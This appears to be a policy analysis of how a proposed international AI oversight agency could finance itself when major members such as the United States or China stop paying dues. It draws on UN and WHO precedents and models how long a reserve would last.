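The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice. When the country joined in 1948, Congress said it could leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current year. The United States left owing about $260 million. The WHO cut its budget for 2026–2027 to $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than first proposed, and lost a quarter of its staff, according to Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026). Other members agreed to a 20 per cent rise in dues, which prevented deeper cuts.

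On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system, including the UN Population Fund and the main climate treaty. The administration had reviewed its memberships together and left those it considered contrary to American interests. An AI agency could lose a large member in a review like this even if it had never ruled against that member.

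A member that stops paying can do less financial harm by leaving than by staying. Once it leaves, the agency can divide its share among the other members. If it stays, the agency keeps billing it, and the others may refuse to cover a debt that it still formally owes. But if the agency is an inspectorate, its inspectors would probably lose access to the country's laboratories when the member leaves.

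### Taking away votes and services

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if circumstances beyond the member's control prevent it from paying.

The rule was first tested against a great power in the 1960s. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for some peacekeeping operations, arguing that the Assembly had no right to charge them. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of the operations in the Middle East and the Congo counted as UN expenses that members had to share. In July 1962 the judges advised, by nine votes to five, that they did.

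Neither country gave way, and by late 1964 the Soviet debt had passed the two-year limit. The United States wanted the Assembly to take away the Soviet vote under Article 19. Members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, so they held almost the whole session without voting. In August 1965 the United States stopped pressing the point and said it would claim the same freedom to refuse payment if it had strong reasons. The law was clear, but most members cared more about keeping the Soviet Union in the UN than about collecting the debt.

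The United States has lost its vote in a UN body for non-payment. In 2011 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, admitted Palestine. American laws from the 1990s barred funding for any UN agency that did so, so the United States stopped paying its 22 per cent of the dues. It lost its vote in 2013 but did not resume payments. It left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 with a promise to repay about $619 million, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. An AI agency's founders fear a similar case, in which a decision by the members leads directly to the loss of the largest contribution.

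The threat of losing the vote may have worked better in 2026. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, from the newsletter casquebleu, estimated in 2025 that the United States would need to pay around $1 billion to keep its Assembly vote in 2027, and called this highly unlikely. By mid-September 2026, the United States had paid nearly that much, including $160 million from early in the year. The UN said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. American officials linked payment to reform, so keeping the vote may not have been their main reason for paying.

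Even when the rule works, it allows a large permanent debt. A country that owes just under two years' dues can keep its vote by paying one year's dues every year, without ever reducing what it owes. If the example agency used the UN scale, the United States could owe almost $220 million indefinitely, more than twice the $100 million reserve. An AI agency would do better to suspend votes after six months or a year. Some debts also go unpaid whatever the deadline. Eurasia Review's *United Nations Issues* describes about $328 million in American peacekeeping arrears from before 2001, most of it from years when the United States insisted on paying a smaller share than the UN charged.

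The effect of the penalty also depends on how much power the vote carries. The United States would keep its Security Council veto even if it lost its vote in the General Assembly. In the two-country council that MIRI proposes, suspending one country's vote would give the other sole control of the budget, so neither is likely to accept such a rule.

The agency could also withhold services, as the ITU does. Curl suggests suspending access to an AI agency's reports, meetings, model evaluations, computing power or emergency help. Several of these would be bad penalties for a regulator. Stopping evaluations of a debtor's models would give a hostile government what it wanted, and refusing help during an accident could also harm people in other countries.

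The agency would do better to withhold something that the debtor wants but that oversight doesn't depend on, such as confidential inspection findings about its rivals. The United States and China would both value those findings, although a country that stopped receiving them might start to suspect its rival of cheating. The agency could also charge interest, which at 6 per cent would add $6.6 million a year to a debt of $110 million. That might persuade a government that is only deciding which bills to pay first to put the agency ahead of other creditors, but one that withholds its dues on principle won't pay the interest either.

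### Members that cannot pay

CERN suspended Greece's fees in 2011 for good reasons. Curl explains that closing Greek research institutes to pay CERN would have nearly stopped research in the country, and defaulting would have harmed collaborations between Greek and foreign scientists. The new payment plan avoided both outcomes and let Greece remain a member.

The agency can afford to let a member defer its dues when the debt is small. Greece would owe the example agency less than $2 million a year under either the UN scale or per-head dues, so the reserve could cover its missed payments for years. The agency could let members apply for a published repayment plan and keep their votes while they follow it. It could limit total deferred dues to perhaps $10 million. A rich member with large dues should not qualify. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 in a United Nations debate, complained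 that one member was responsible for a disproportionate share of the arrears "despite having the capacity to pay".

Many smaller states also fall behind. By the end of September 2026, 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular dues in full. Only 55 members had paid within the 30 days allowed. The 51 debtors besides the United States owed roughly $150 million in total, an average of about $3 million each.

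Lower bills don't solve this by themselves. The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exports of conventional weapons, charges its members a minimum of $100 a year, yet its payment tables show many small states with bills unpaid for more than a year. The sums are so small that the cause is probably often administrative, such as a ministry with no budget line for the treaty or an invoice that reached the wrong office. For these members, a reminder or an option to pay several years at once may work better than a penalty. The treaty suspends the votes of members two years behind, but it also lets them agree on a payment plan.

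Missed payments by poor countries would matter more if dues were per head. Under the UN scale, the least developed countries would pay at most $50,000 each, so the agency would lose little more than $2 million if all of them defaulted. With per-head dues, it would lose $60 million a year if poor countries with a combined billion people fell behind. The agency would therefore be less vulnerable to one rich country defaulting but more vulnerable to defaults by many poor ones, which may be unable to pay at the same time, for instance in a global recession.

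### How long the example agency could last

The example agency has a budget of $500 million, frozen in cash, and a full reserve of $100 million. Suppose that one member stops paying altogether but does not leave, and the agency keeps spending at the planned rate. The others pay in full, in equal monthly instalments. The reserve opens automatically, so there is no release vote for the debtor's allies to block. Nobody refills it, it earns no interest, and there is no other emergency. The reserve then lasts:

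*months = 12 × reserve ÷ yearly dues that members withhold*

| Who stops paying | Yearly gap, UN scale | Reserve lasts | Yearly gap, per-head dues | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110M | 11 months | $21M | 4 years 9 months |
| China | $100M | 12 months | $85M | 14 months |
| India | $5.5M | 18 years | $89M | 13 months |
| United States and China | $210M | Under 6 months | $106M | 11 months |
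| United States and India | $116M | 10 months | $110M | 11 months |
| China and India | $106M | 11 months | $174M | 7 months |

Whether dues follow population or the UN scale matters a great deal if the United States or India stops paying, but very little if China does. If the United States and China both stopped paying, perhaps because neither wanted inspectors in its laboratories, per-head dues would let the agency last nearly twice as long as the UN scale would. But per-head dues would also let India cause a shortage, which it could not do under the UN scale.

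A dues formula that gives population and GDP equal weight would make the reserve last longest if the largest payer defaulted. The reserve would last about 14 months without China, 16 without the United States and more than 22 without India. The improvement over pure per-head dues is small, however, because China would still owe about $84 million.

The timing of payments changes these results a little. If every other member paid in January, as in earlier examples, an American default under the UN scale would leave the agency with $490 million for the year, including the reserve. The money would run out around 24 December instead of in late November.

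Late payment by other members would shorten the life of the reserve much more under per-head dues than under the UN scale. If the United States defaulted and 5 per cent of the other members' dues also went unpaid, the reserve would last about nine months under the UN scale, instead of the 11 months it would last if all the others paid. With per-head dues, it would last a little over two years instead of almost five, because the shortfall from the other members would be larger than the American one.

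Early cuts would help a lot. If the agency cut its spending by 10 per cent as soon as the United States defaulted, the reserve would last 20 months under the UN scale. With per-head dues, a cut of about 4 per cent would cover the whole gap without using the reserve. But managers would have to act before they knew whether the money was only late. The United States settled its 2025 UN dues about 19 months after the deadline. By then, an agency on the UN scale that had made no cuts would have been out of money for most of a year.

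Once the reserve is empty, the agency can spend only what the remaining payers send. Without the United States, it would have $390 million a year under the UN scale and $479 million with per-head dues. If China stopped paying too, it would have $290 million or $394 million. It could still inspect on those budgets, but a continuing budget of $500 million would commit it to paying staff and suppliers more than it had. The treaty should let the director-general cut spending to match expected income without asking members for a new budget.

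### Securing the money in advance

The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* sorts UN reforms by who has the authority to carry them out. The founders of an AI agency should ask who would have the authority to carry out each remedy for non-payment, and they should ask before any member defaults. Members will find it much harder to agree on a remedy afterward, especially if the debtor can veto it.

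The agency could require each member to deposit a year's dues when it joins. If a member stopped paying, the agency would use that member's deposit before drawing on the common reserve. Under the UN scale, the deposit and reserve together would cover an American default for about 23 months, compared with 11 for the reserve alone. The largest payers, which could do the most damage by defaulting, would provide the largest deposits. A rich government could easily afford this. At 4 per cent interest, a $110 million deposit would cost the United States $4.4 million a year.

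The agency would need the cash itself, because money that a parliament has approved can be cancelled before a government sends it. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025) describes a July 2025 law that cancelled $7.67 billion in foreign affairs funding for that year. The Better World Campaign calculates that the cancellations cut the American accounts for dues and peacekeeping by roughly 45 per cent.

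A deposit would give the agency more time but probably wouldn't make a powerful state pay, because $110 million is a small sum for the United States or China. The rules on refunds would matter more. Refunding deposits to members that leave would give a government in a dispute a small reason to go, but never refunding them might deter some governments from joining. The agency could return a member's deposit at the end of the notice period, after subtracting any debts.

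An endowment could be much smaller if it only had to replace one country's dues. At 4 per cent a year, replacing American dues under the UN scale would take $2.75 billion, compared with $12.5 billion for the whole budget. If dues were set per head, replacing American dues would take about $525 million, which a few foundations or governments might conceivably give. Replacing either India's or China's per-head dues would take over $2 billion.

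The endowment would not cause members to leave, because it involves no threat against them, but they might pay less reliably once they knew the agency could manage without their money. The agency would also have to choose carefully where to keep the fund. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. International organisations usually have legal immunities, but a fund held entirely in one country would depend on that country respecting them.

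### Putting pressure on the debtor

Members could agree to stop selling advanced AI chips to any state more than a year behind on its dues. This would frighten most countries, because they cannot make such chips themselves. But Curl observes that Japanese, Dutch and American companies dominate the supply chain, so the United States would be one of the countries enforcing the ban. Other members could cut off its access to essential machinery or manufacturing, but they would damage their own companies over a debt of $110 million. American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips, so a further ban would be a weaker threat and would give China more reason to build its own.

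Chip restrictions would cost far more than the debt, so a powerful debtor would doubt that anyone would impose them. If members did, the debtor might leave the agency and put its laboratories out of inspectors' reach. Chip restrictions make more sense as a response to secret training or refused inspections, where the danger could justify the cost.

Closing markets to the debtor's AI products has a similar problem, since hospitals and businesses in other countries would lose tools they rely on. Under a narrower version, the agency would stop certifying new models from a country in arrears, but existing products would stay on sale. This would give companies a reason to press their government to pay, but they might also press it to leave the treaty, particularly if their home market was large enough to sustain them. A delay in certification would hurt small developers first, although they had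 no part in the government's decision.

The debt could be collected from companies without banning anything. The treaty could require other members to place a small charge on the sales of the debtor's AI companies in their territory and send the proceeds to the agency. If American companies sold $50 billion of AI services a year in those countries, a 0.22 per cent charge would raise the missing $110 million. The companies could pay it easily, and the agency would no longer need the American government to pay.

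The American government might well retaliate, though. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That tax would have raised far more money, but the dispute was partly about another country's right to charge American companies at all. A charge that the United States had accepted in the treaty would have a stronger legal basis than Canada's tax, but collecting it would still require many governments to each risk a trade dispute for a share of $110 million.

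The founders could reduce that risk by having every country's AI companies pay a small charge from the start and subtracting the proceeds from their home country's dues. The United States would then owe less, and its government could ask Congress for less each year. Companies would pay under ordinary national laws, and because the charge would predate any dispute, it would not look like a punishment. A government could still repeal its own law, but it would have to do so openly, and other members could keep collecting the charge on sales in their own markets.
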